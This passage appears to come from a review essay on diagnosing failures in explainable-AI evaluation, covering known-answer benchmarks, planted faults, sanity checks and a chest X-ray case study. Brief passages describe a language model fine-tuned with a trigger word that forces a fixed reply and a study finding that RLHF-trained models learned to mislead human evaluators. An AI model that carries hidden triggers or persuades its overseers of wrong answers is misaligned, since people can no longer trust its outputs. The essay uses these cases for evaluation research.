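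High accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, though. Suppose b always equals a in the data. Then 2a − b also equals a, so models that learned a, b or 2a − b are all perfectly accurate. But at a = b = 1, their correct explanations are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1). *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a similar problem in practice, where test data often contain the same shortcut as the training data, so a model that relies on it still scores well.

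Cases the model gets wrong are especially informative. When b = 0, both explanations in the table would be (2, 0), and no test could separate them. They differ only where the model departs from the data. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) applies this idea to circuits, which are small parts of a language model proposed as explanations of how it does a task. Most of the circuits it tests reproduce the model's correct answers much better than its particular wrong ones. A circuit that reproduces only the model's correct answers may describe the task instead of the model.

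*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* avoids the problem by taking the reference from the model's behaviour. The researcher removes one part of the input at a time, and the part's importance is the resulting change in output:

importance of part j = f(x) − f(x without part j)

In the 2a − b example, this gives (2, 0), which correctly describes the model. The approach builds on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds. A researcher can remove a bird's beak or wings without leaving a hole in the image, which avoids much of the doubt about erased images.

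The formula can still fail when either of two features is enough to produce the output. If a model's output is the larger of a and b, and both equal 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1. The reference then gives both features an importance of zero, although the model used nothing else. An explanation that gives each feature half the credit would score badly, even though neither the model nor the explanation method is at fault.

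### Simple and handcrafted models

Akhavan Rahnama favours taking reference explanations from models simple enough to read. A logistic regression, for instance, computes the log odds of a class by adding up each feature's value times its weight. He and his colleagues use those products as the reference explanation. They come from the model itself, so nobody has to guess what it learned.

This removes the doubt about the model, but the evaluator still has to choose a reference that measures what the method is supposed to measure. Some researchers use the weights alone as the reference, which would favour method B over method A in the earlier four-feature risk model.

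*XAI-Units* applies the idea to neural networks by setting the weights by hand, so that each network follows a known rule exactly. This helped its researchers find a fault in Captum, a popular software library, rather than in the model or the design of the explanation method. The method, DeepLIFT, traces the output back through the network relative to a baseline input, but Captum's implementation applied a normalisation step at the wrong point. As a result, the average error was 62.9 on a network where it should have been close to zero. With the step in the right place, the error was 0.000.

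The main doubt is whether results on such models carry over to ordinary ones. In one *XAI-Units* test, some features cancel the effect of others. The table shows the mean squared error of four methods, so lower is better.

| Method | Handcrafted network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| LIME (lasso version) | 0.092 | 0.113 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
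| Kernel SHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 |

Integrated Gradients ranks third on the handcrafted network and first on the trained one. The researchers suspect that cancellation in the handcrafted network pushes gradients to zero, leaving gradient-based methods nothing to measure, while a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons. If so, this weakness of gradient-based methods matters less in practice than the handcrafted network suggests.

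But in the trained column, a mismatch with the reference could again be the fault of either the network or the explanation method, because the reference comes from the intended rule and the trained networks didn't follow that rule exactly. The change in ranking is therefore a reason for caution about carrying results over, but it doesn't measure how well Integrated Gradients works on real networks. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that known-answer benchmarks can only partially validate a method, because no set of artificial cases covers every real one. Failing a simple case is stronger evidence against a method than passing is in its favor.

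### Models with a planted fault

Researchers can get closer to real conditions by training an ordinary network on data with a deliberate flaw. They don't know everything the network learned, but they can confirm that it has the fault they planted and then check whether the explanations reveal it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network could sort backgrounds without animals with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to rely on the background. They compared heatmaps from 15 methods with a reference that put all the importance on the background, using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. A looser reference gave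 scores of 0.78 to 0.98, but it was partly built from each method's own heatmap of the background, which makes high scores easier to get.

They also flipped the labels of 10% of the training images. For a given mislabelled image, the heatmaps from a network trained on the wrong label and from one trained on the right label had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99. Heatmaps therefore wouldn't have exposed the bad labels, and an evaluator who sees a normal heatmap can't rule out this kind of fault. The heatmaps may still be faithful, because they show which parts of an image the network used, and a network can use the same parts of a dog photo whether it labels the dog correctly or as a bird.

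A later study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), added a stricter check on the model and a measure of false alarms. The researchers planted a hospital tag on hand X-rays of children who hadn't reached puberty. They also added the tag to X-rays that the network had placed in other age groups. They counted the network as relying on the tag if more than 85% of these X-rays moved to the pre-puberty group. To count as normal, a network had to stay below 10% for every planted signal.

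The table shows how closely heatmaps of tagged X-rays resembled a reference that highlights only the tag.

| Method | Network that relies on the tag | Normal network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network used it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the network ignored it. Since the researchers had verified both networks, highlighting the ignored tag counts against the explanation methods. This result also agrees with the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues. The methods did worse with a blurred background, which they struggled to reveal even when the network relied on it.

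The study concludes that heatmaps don't reveal a shortcut the evaluator doesn't already suspect. But on X-rays without the tag, heatmaps from the two networks had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, which the researchers' scale counts as weak, so comparing the two sets might have raised suspicion. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) develops this kind of comparison and argues that some methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. However, an evaluator with one suspect model rarely has a clean copy to compare it with.

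A planted fault can test both an explanation method and a metric. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) plants a shortcut to check whether the explanation method that scores best on its faithfulness tests is also good at revealing the shortcut.

### Swapping one component at a time

An evaluator who can't build a model with a known answer can still change one component and hold the others fixed. If one explanation method scores badly across different models, the method or its software is the likely cause. If several very different methods score badly on one model and well on others, the model is more likely at fault.

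One experiment in *XAI-Units* works this way. The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama language model to give one fixed reply whenever a certain trigger word appeared in the prompt, and made a second version that responded to the trigger more reliably. They then measured roughly what share of the total importance each explanation assigned to the trigger word.

| Method | First version | More reliable version |
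|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.01 | 0.04 |

Feature ablation removes one word at a time and records the effect. Its score rose from 0.08 to 1.00 when only the model changed, so the first score was probably low because the first version had learned the trigger only weakly. Integrated Gradients stayed close to zero with both versions, which suggests that the fault was in the method. But it matched the reference exactly on several handcrafted networks. The researchers suggest that it suits text poorly because it moves gradually from one input to another, and nothing exists halfway between two words. The fault can therefore lie in the combination of a method and a type of model.

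Swapping explanation methods can mislead if the methods are too similar. In another *XAI-Units* test, for a convolutional network, three methods placed 94% to 96% of the importance on the shape that determined the label. For a vision transformer, they placed only 68% to 71% there. The researchers suspect that the transformer used more of the background. But all three methods rely on gradients, and a shared weakness on transformers would produce the same numbers. Adding a method that covers parts of the image would have made the comparison more informative.

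The approach also works for written explanations. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026) describes a system in which a detector decides what caused an incident and a language model explains the decision. The study ran language models through different software frameworks and rated 50 of the explanations. Four were unfaithful, and all four came from the same language model, two through each framework. That model had written 20 of the 50 explanations, so the chance of all four coming from it at random was only about 2%. The language model is probably the source of the fault, and it is part of the explanation method in this system because the detector makes the decision.

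The same study shows that an explanation can describe the model correctly even when the model is wrong. In 26 incidents, the detector's decision was wrong, but every accepted explanation still gave the cause the detector had chosen, as the instructions required. A reader who knew the true cause might have blamed the explanation for the detector's mistake.

Finally, the evaluator can test the model directly, without the explanation method. *RoentMod* (2025) describes two ways to do this for chest X-rays. The evaluator can test for a particular shortcut, which requires suspecting it beforehand, or edit the image to see whether the diagnosis changes. Editing often involves an image generator, which can add features the evaluator didn't request.

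### The dispute over scrambled models

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* holds that an evaluator can reject an explanation method if its heatmap stays the same after randomisation, provided that the task requires the heatmap to change. Akhavan Rahnama objects that a randomised network may still work, because networks can learn useful things even from random labels. This is a fair objection to the version of the test that trains a network on shuffled labels, but a poor one to the version that scrambles the weights, because that network isn't trained afterwards.

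Two other objections are stronger. The first is that the choice of task can hide a method's sensitivity to the model. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found this with pictures of two objects, and also by keeping the picture the same and changing only the task. Earlier work had found that guided backpropagation's heatmap of an ordinary handwritten digit differed little between a random network and one trained to name the digit. When the study instead trained a network to say whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, its heatmap of an ordinary digit looked clearly different from the random network's.

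The other objection is that scrambling leaves part of the model intact. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network*, identify several ways this can happen when the evaluator starts with the layers nearest the output:

- Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When the researchers scrambled one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores. The heatmap hardly changed, and it was right not to.
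- If the untouched lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, nothing above them can respond to it either. A faithful heatmap leaves the lake dark before and after.
- Strong signals from the lower layers tend to stay influential under random weights. By the researchers' formula, if one group of signals is ten times as strong as another group of the same size, the weaker group outweighs it at a neuron only about 3% of the time.

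Because random noise does so well on the test, a noisy method can also outrank a more faithful one. Binder and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. Several of these researchers helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that does poorly on the test, but that has no bearing on whether their arguments are sound.

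Neither objection accounts for every failure. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) found that guided backpropagation and several related methods barely responded to the upper layers of a network, and cited a mathematical proof that supports this. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test as a supplementary check and finds that one of its own methods, SplitLRP, ranks the pixels almost identically after the last three layers of a network are randomized. The method is the more likely cause, because the network has no skip connections, and its intact lower layers would explain some similarity but hardly a correlation of about 1.00.

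*REPEAT* (2024) uses a revised test that measures how much more disordered explanations are for a random network than for a trained one. A method that always returns noise would score about zero, so the test no longer rewards noise. But it still assumes that explanations of a random network should look random, which Binder and colleagues dispute.

When a heatmap stays the same after the model is scrambled, an evaluator can learn more from that result by first checking how much the model's outputs changed. If they changed a lot, and the picture contains several objects the heatmap could have highlighted, the result counts against the explanation method.

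### More suspects in a human study

In a human study, the participants and the interface can also affect the result. Akhavan Rahnama considers studies in which participants use an explanation to predict the model's output. Participants may fail because they misunderstood the task, not because the explanation was bad, or succeed by relying on what they already knew. He adds that an explanation can fail a comparison with human reasoning simply because the model works in an unusual way. Both points are correct, but suitable comparison groups can separate many of these causes.

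Participants may reject a model without using the explanation, in which case the rejection is not evidence about the explanation. In a 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, 54 people acted as quality testers and rated whether a company should sell a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating for the model with flipped labels was 1 or 2, depending on the heatmap method. People rejected it because its predictions were visibly wrong, and they seldom mentioned the heatmaps. For the model that relied on backgrounds, the medians were 2 or 3, and some participants still recommended it, although most said the heatmap didn't highlight what they expected.

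Prior knowledge and distrust can also change the result. In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues warned some of their 200 participants that the model might rely on spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings for two of the conditions. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines, such as stripes.

| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
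|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

With TCAV, only people who received the warning clearly rejected the faulty model. But the warning also lowered the median rating of the sound model, even among people who saw no explanation. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Still, an evaluator who tests an explanation on people who already expect a fault may mistake their suspicion for a response to the explanation.

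The interface is easier to test, because the evaluator can show the same explanation in a different way. If a heatmap fails as a bright overlay that hides the lungs but works beside the original X-ray, neither the model nor the explanation method needs replacing. The evaluator can check participants' understanding by asking them what the colours mean before the study begins, and check for prior distrust by recording how often they accept correct predictions without any explanation. A questionnaire that asks only how much radiologists trust the system can't separate these causes.

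### What each pattern of results points to

| Result | Most likely cause | Useful further check |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation highlights a suspicious cue, and altering the cue changes the output | The model | Alter a random area of the same size |
| The explanation highlights the cue, and altering it has no effect | The explanation method | Look for a second cue that carries the same information |
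| The model clearly used a feature, but the explanation omits it | The explanation method | Check the software on a simple model |
| The explanation matches the data's rule but not the model's behaviour | The explanation method | Test cases the model gets wrong |
| The explanation is unstable, and so is the model's own gradient | The model, which may still be correct | Compare several methods on the same model |
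| The deletion score depends on what fills the hole | The test | Use realistic replacements |
| One method does badly on many different models | The explanation method or its software | Try another implementation |
| People accept correct predictions alone but reject them with the explanation | The explanation or the interface | Show the same explanation differently |
| People reject correct predictions with and without the explanation | Prior distrust or lack of knowledge | Measure trust and knowledge beforehand |
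| People accept wrong predictions only when they see the explanation | A persuasive explanation | Compare it with a placebo |
| Experts use the explanation well, but novices don't | The participants' knowledge or the interface | Give novices more training |

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives an example of the third pattern. It examines cases in which a language model copied the correct answer from a text that contradicted what the model had learned in training. In some of these cases, none of the five words or word fragments with the highest scores matched the answer. They were common words, descriptions near the answer or parts of the question. Since the model had copied the answer, the fault probably lies in the explanation method.

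These patterns indicate where to look first, and more than one component can be at fault. For example, radiologists may accept correct diagnoses shown without an explanation but reject them when a heatmap highlights the metal token. The table suggests a fault in the explanation or the interface, but a swap test may show that the model is at fault.

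## Going back to an earlier stage after a failure

XAIHealth's worked example, a system that looks for COVID-19 pneumonia in chest X-rays, passed the automated stage but failed the evaluation with radiologists, so it went back to the start. The published results are detailed enough to check whether an earlier stage should have caught the problem and whether anyone identified what needed fixing.

### The chest X-ray case from start to finish

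Amengual-Alcover and colleagues began with ResNet18, a small standard image classifier, and drew the heatmaps with Grad-CAM. The X-rays came from Son Espases University Hospital in Palma, Spain. For the human stage, they used the radiologists' answers from an earlier trial of the trust measure by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues.

| Stage | Measure | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-evaluation | Accuracy of the model | 0.80 | Continue |
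| Automated | Faithfulness | Skipped, for lack of a validated metric | Continue |
| Automated | Stability (local Lipschitz estimate), limit 0.1 | Mean 0.082, standard deviation 0.108 | Pass |
| Human | F1 trust score of two radiologists | 0.17 and 0.03 | Return to the start |

The two participants were the hospital's head radiologist and an assistant doctor. Each judged 80 images, 40 of which both saw. The screen showed the X-ray, the prediction and the most important parts of the heatmap, and the participants could only agree or disagree with the prediction and explanation together. Both disagreed in most cases.

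Amengual-Alcover and colleagues conclude that the system isn't suitable for real use until trust is restored. They don't describe a repair or a second round, so the case shows what triggers a return to an earlier stage, but we can't tell from it whether returning helps.

### What the early stages let through

The model was weaker than you would expect from its accuracy. On 674 validation images, it found 46 of the 57 COVID-19 cases but also raised 127 false alarms, so only 27% of its alarms were correct. A model that always answered "healthy" would have been right on 617 images, or 92%.

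That constant answer would also have missed every sick patient, whereas the network caught 81% of them and cleared 79% of the healthy ones. With equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, about 80% of its alarms would have been correct. But only one validation image in twelve showed the disease, so a radiologist would see nearly three false alarms for every true one. An entry check that compared accuracy with the constant answer, or looked at precision, would have revealed the problem before anyone drew a heatmap.

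Miró-Nicolau and colleagues defend the false alarms by arguing that missing an illness is worse, and say they wanted an imperfect system to test their trust measure on. An imperfect system is reasonable for testing a measure, but XAIHealth requires a model of adequate efficacy at the start, and this one passed. The validation set is also unclear. The preprint describes cutting the data to 420 images and keeping a quarter for validation, which would be about 105 images, not 674.

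The stability result passed, but its standard deviation was larger than its mean, which implies that some heatmaps were much less stable than average. If the scores were lognormally distributed, as positive numbers with a long tail often are, about a quarter of the images would have exceeded the limit of 0.1. A few extreme scores could produce the same spread, so the true share might be much smaller. Reporting the share of images above the limit would have settled this.

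### Two versions of the radiologists' answers

The preprint and the 2026 journal article, *Toward a novel measure of user trust in XAI systems*, report the same number of correct predictions that the radiologists accepted, but different numbers of incorrect predictions that they accepted.

| | First radiologist, preprint | First radiologist, journal | Second radiologist, preprint | Second radiologist, journal |
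|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 7 of 64 | 7 of 64 | 1 of 64 | 1 of 64 |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 14 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 13 of 14 | 1 of 16 |
| F1 calculated from these counts | 0.165 | 0.192 | 0.026 | 0.030 |

These counts suggest opposite problems. In the preprint, the first radiologist accepted 88% of the wrong predictions and 11% of the right ones, as if the heatmaps made errors look convincing. In the journal version, the same radiologist distrusted predictions across the board, accepting about one in nine whether it was right or wrong. The first problem would make it urgent to examine the explanation method, while the second could come from the heatmaps, the screen or a dislike of AI. F1 is nearly the same in both versions, so an evaluator who looked only at F1 wouldn't know which problem to solve.

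The published figures are not enough to tell which version is correct. The journal article reports that the first radiologist trusted 21 images with a precision of 0.33, which fits the preprint's counts and not the article's own table. But for the 40 shared images, it reports that the first radiologist trusted six and the second none, which fits the reversed counts.

The journal's counts are more plausible than the preprint's. The preprint reports that, on the shared images, the second radiologist accepted all eight wrong predictions and none of the 32 right ones. A radiologist would have to be able to tell right predictions from wrong ones to misjudge every one, so swapped labels are a likelier explanation. Someone with access to the original answers could check.

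Amengual-Alcover and colleagues use the preprint's definitions of precision and recall, which are swapped in the journal version. Their precision of 0.11 for the first radiologist is therefore a recall in the journal's terms, and their recall of 0.33 is a precision.

### Why the radiologists said no

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues followed up with a questionnaire about a few extreme cases to find out whether the radiologists distrusted the prediction or the heatmap. In some questions, they told participants that a radiologist had diagnosed the X-ray as diseased or healthy, and asked whether the participants agreed. In another, they asked whether the X-ray showed any disease.

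Six of the answers come from a radiologist who had earlier rejected the system's output for the same image. In four, the radiologist agreed with the network's correct prediction, so disagreement over the diagnosis can't explain the rejection. In the other two, the radiologist disagreed with the network's diagnosis, which was wrong in one case and, according to the hospital's label, right in the other.

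The questionnaire removed the heatmap and the AI at the same time, so a radiologist who dislikes AI would give the same answers as one who dislikes the heatmaps. The four matching cases therefore can't establish that the heatmap was at fault, though they seem to suggest it and the preprint draws that conclusion from one of them. Showing the network's prediction without a heatmap, but still labelled as the network's, would have separated the two explanations. The researchers also chose the cases because they were extreme, so four out of six isn't an estimate of how often the heatmap was to blame.

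The researchers hid all heatmap pixels below an importance threshold and tried four thresholds. Trust fell as the display showed more pixels. If the X-rays were comparable at each threshold, the predictions can't explain the drop, and at least part of the problem lay in the heatmap or in how much of it the radiologists saw.

The researchers explained the low scores differently in the two versions of the paper. In the preprint, they suspected a bias against AI and added that the scores fit a known weakness of Grad-CAM, which enlarges a coarse map to the size of the image and can misplace the highlighted area. In the journal article, they defended Grad-CAM as a reliable choice and attributed the scores to the network's errors, which they said lowered trust in later predictions, including correct ones. Comparing the radiologists' early and late answers would test this explanation.

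A better model would probably not have been enough. Both versions report that the radiologists together rejected 120 of the 128 correct predictions they saw. Unless earlier errors caused nearly all of those rejections, the radiologists would have responded in much the same way to a retrained network with the same heatmaps and the same screen.

### Which part to repair and what to test again

After a failure, XAIHealth provides only one way back, to the pre-evaluation phase. That is a safe default, but how much of the earlier work remains valid depends on the repair.

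| Part at fault | Typical repair | Automated tests to rerun | Human tests to rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Retrain it or correct its data | The entry check and all tests of the explanations | All |
| Explanation method | Replace it or fix its software | All tests of the explanations | All |
| Interface | Change what the screen shows | Tests of the displayed explanation, if its content changed | Understanding, then trust and reliance |
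| Metric or pass mark | Replace or correct it | The new test, on every method, including rejected ones | Only for methods that newly pass |
| Participants | Train them or recruit the intended users | None | All, with the new participants |

Interface repairs can change the explanation itself. In the X-ray case, the stability test seems to have used the full Grad-CAM heatmaps, while the radiologists saw only the pixels above a threshold. Suppose a pixel's importance drops from 0.91 to 0.89 after a slight change to the X-ray. The full heatmap barely changes, but with a threshold of 0.9 the pixel disappears from the screen. The displayed heatmap can therefore be much less stable than the tested one. Hiding part of a heatmap can also make it less faithful by leaving out regions the model used.

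A failure in the human stage can also reveal a gap in the automated one. No test in the X-ray case checked whether Grad-CAM described this network correctly. An evaluator could go back to the start, add a deletion or swap test, though both are imperfect, and run it on Grad-CAM and some alternatives. The evaluator should also try the new test on methods that the old tests rejected.

Sometimes a study fails because of who took part, since an explanation can suit one group and not another. Among the studies that Gambetti and colleagues reviewed, some found heatmaps and similar explanations especially useful for less experienced clinicians, while less experienced users of a spine-fracture system found the system more demanding. Blaming the participants is the most tempting diagnosis because it leaves the system unchanged, but recruiting new ones is a legitimate repair only if the first group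 weren't the system's intended users. The head radiologist at the hospital that supplied the X-rays was plainly an intended user.

When several parts could have caused the failure, it makes sense to start with the ones that are quickest to check. Showing a radiologist twenty predictions without heatmaps takes less than an hour, and changing a threshold takes minutes. Retraining the network invalidates the results of every later stage, so an evaluator should first have evidence that the model is at fault, or else combine retraining with any other repairs and retest once.

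### Why a retrained model needs a full retest

Earlier results may not apply to a retrained network, because its explanations may change. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, found that this can happen even when the data and the design stay the same. They trained the same type of network several times to detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, changing only details such as the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. The networks were about equally accurate, at around 76%.

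To compare two networks, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from an explanation which network it came from. If M is the classifier's accuracy, the consistency of the two networks is

C = 1 − 2 · |M − 0.5|

C is 1 when the classifier can only guess (M is 0.5) and 0 when it is always right. For SHAP explanations of the chest X-ray networks, the average consistency was 0.33, which means the classifier was right about 83% of the time. For Integrated Gradients, it was 0.17. Combining three networks into one system hardly helped, giving a consistency of 0.34. Support vector machines, an older kind of model whose training is much less random, reached 0.94 on handwritten digits.

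This measure can exaggerate the practical difference. A classifier may pick up a faint pattern across thousands of pixels that no radiologist would notice, so a consistency of 0.33 doesn't mean two-thirds of each heatmap changed. But Watson and colleagues also show differences in the lungs and heart, where a radiologist would look.

Passing the same automated tests again doesn't show that the explanations are the same. Two common metrics, infidelity and sensitivity, were only weakly correlated with consistency (0.4 and −0.3). The metrics can still be sound, because two networks' explanations can differ while each is faithful to its own network. So radiologists' approval of the old heatmaps is weak evidence about the new ones. An evaluator who can't repeat the full study every time could at least show a few radiologists unlabeled old and new heatmaps for the same X-rays, and run the full study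 if the radiologists can tell them apart.

### Other redesigns

Detailed accounts that run from a failed user study through a repair to a new test are hard to find. The closest is Mohseni and colleagues' account of their fake-news assistant. User studies led the team to revisit the display in one case and an imbalance in the training data in another. The team reports that an earlier round of data cleaning improved the model, but gives no before-and-after results for the two problems that users revealed.

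The team could have found the imbalance without users, by counting the fake and true stories or comparing the model's average confidence in each. Users weren't needed to discover that a constant answer beat the X-ray network, either. A team that returns to an earlier stage can therefore add a simple test there for whatever the late stage found, so that the next version doesn't use up participants on the same fault.

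Gambetti and colleagues describe a focus group on diabetes risk in which practitioners found SHAP explanations informative but too complex, and preferred bar charts that compared the patient with others and suggested what to do. They also describe a study of blood orders for chest surgery, in which 63 clinicians saw the model's result alone, with a SHAP chart, or with the chart and a clinical explanation. The last version significantly improved trust, satisfaction and acceptance. Both SHAP versions used the same model and scores, so a team that saw the chart fail on its own might have replaced a sound method instead of adding a few sentences from a clinician.

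If the lack of negative views in that survey reflects what researchers usually find or publish, researchers using a framework that sends them back to an earlier stage only after a clearly negative response will almost never go back. The X-ray case is unusual partly because its measure could show a failure.

### Tuning a method to its metric

Each return to an earlier stage gives the method another chance to pass for the wrong reason, such as having been optimised for the metric. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) relates this risk to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Methods built to raise a score may differ from the methods on which the metric was checked, so those checks may not apply to them.

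Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show how poorly a score can reflect what it is supposed to measure. They used comprehensiveness, the fall in a model's confidence when the evaluator removes the words an explanation highlights. A text with missing words is easy to recognise, so they added a detector that checks whether the input is complete. The system gave its normal prediction for a complete film review, but dropped its confidence in that prediction to zero when the highlighted words were missing.

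| Explanation | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The system's accuracy on complete reviews stayed at 92.4, and the explanations of those reviews didn't change. Even random words then scored higher than any real method had at the start. The detector was a deliberate trick that an honest team wouldn't install. But a team that repeatedly retrains a model and keeps the version that scores best could end up with one that reacts strongly to missing words for no good reason.

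A team can also tune the test instead of the method. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) treats this as an optimisation problem, in which someone searches the commonly accepted settings for those that favour a chosen method. In a test that erased pixels from images of handwritten digits, changing what replaced those pixels was enough to reverse a ranking.

| Method | Pixels replaced with noise | Pixels blurred |
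|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Plain gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Changing how inputs are perturbed can move layer-wise relevance propagation from last place to first. A team whose preferred method failed with noise has a motive to question that choice, and can find published precedents for blurring instead. Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking methods across many settings, which reduces the benefit of choosing a favourable one.

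Luck has a similar effect. Suppose a team tries five equally good versions of a method, and noise in the metric gives their scores a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the highest of the five scores will be about 0.06 above the true value. If the first version narrowly failed, one of the others may pass without being any better.

### Tuning explanations to persuade

A similar problem arises in the human stage, because a team that aims for more trust in the next round can get it by making the explanations more convincing. Amengual-Alcover and colleagues describe complete trust as a score of 1 on precision, recall and F1, and want trust restored before anyone uses the system. Their network was right on 64 of the 80 images that each radiologist saw. Radiologists who accepted every prediction would have scored an F1 of 0.89, far above 0.17, but missed all 16 errors.

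*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examines a fast, automated form of this loop. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. The study found that with an imperfect reward, language models learned to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. For comparison, the researchers rewarded models only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, while human approval rose only slightly or fell, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong output increased much less than under the original reward.

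A design team that changes a heatmap three times is a much weaker optimiser than a training process, and its members can notice when they are only making it look better. The experiments also tested answers and programs, not explanations of a classifier. But a team that seeks approval is still pushed towards making its explanations look better. In the comparison, the models that gave more correct answers also gave unconvincing explanations, which left evaluators unsure. A team that judged its repairs by approval could have discarded that improvement in correctness.

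Reporting acceptance rates for right and wrong predictions separately guards against this, because a repair should raise the first rate but not the second. In the X-ray case, it would also have exposed the discrepancy between the two sets of counts, because calculating the second rate requires knowing how many wrong predictions the radiologists accepted.

### Repeating a study until it passes

Researchers usually accept a 5% risk that a study will find a benefit where none exists. If a team runs five independent studies of explanations that don't help, the chance of at least one false pass is

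1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

If a team runs ten independent studies at the 5% significance level and none of the versions it tests works, the chance of at least one positive result is about 40%. This is true even if the team makes small changes between rounds. A team that stops at the first positive result and reports only that round will present a chance result as evidence that its final repair worked.

One correction is to divide the 5% false-positive risk among the planned studies. With five studies at 1% each, the overall risk is 4.9%. Each study then needs about 50% more participants to keep the same chance of detecting a real benefit. For the improvement from 80% to 85% accuracy considered earlier, that means roughly 1,340 judgements per condition instead of 900.

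Clinicians are too scarce for five studies of the original size, which would take 180 doctors per condition, with 36 new ones in each study. It is more practical to look for faults in small, informal rounds of perhaps five doctors each, and to count none of these rounds as a pass. The team then uses one larger study to decide whether the method passes, which keeps the risk of a false pass at 5%. If the method fails that study and the team goes back to repairs, the next deciding study is a second attempt, and the risk starts to add up again.

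The deciding study needs new participants. Radiologists who saw the first version may remember its false alarms and reject a repaired system, or they may do well because they have already learned how it behaves. The study also needs new X-rays, because people remember striking cases.

The automated stage can hold out some metrics and X-rays in the same way. The team tunes its method with the rest and uses the held-out ones once, at the end. The held-out metric has to work differently from the others. For example, the detector built by Hsia and colleagues would probably fool any test that leaves visible gaps in a text, but would have more trouble with one that swaps in natural words.

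Finally, the team should decide before the first round when to stop. Mohseni and colleagues compare each round with requirements written at the outset, and Gambetti and colleagues recommend checkpoints with measurable criteria. Both rules define when a system is good enough, but a team also needs a rule for giving up. For example, it could allow three cycles, then drop the explanations, switch to a model simple enough to read, or abandon the system. A team that keeps going "until trust is restored" has no such limit and will eventually get a pass, whether because it fixed the problem, persuaded people to trust the system, or got lucky.
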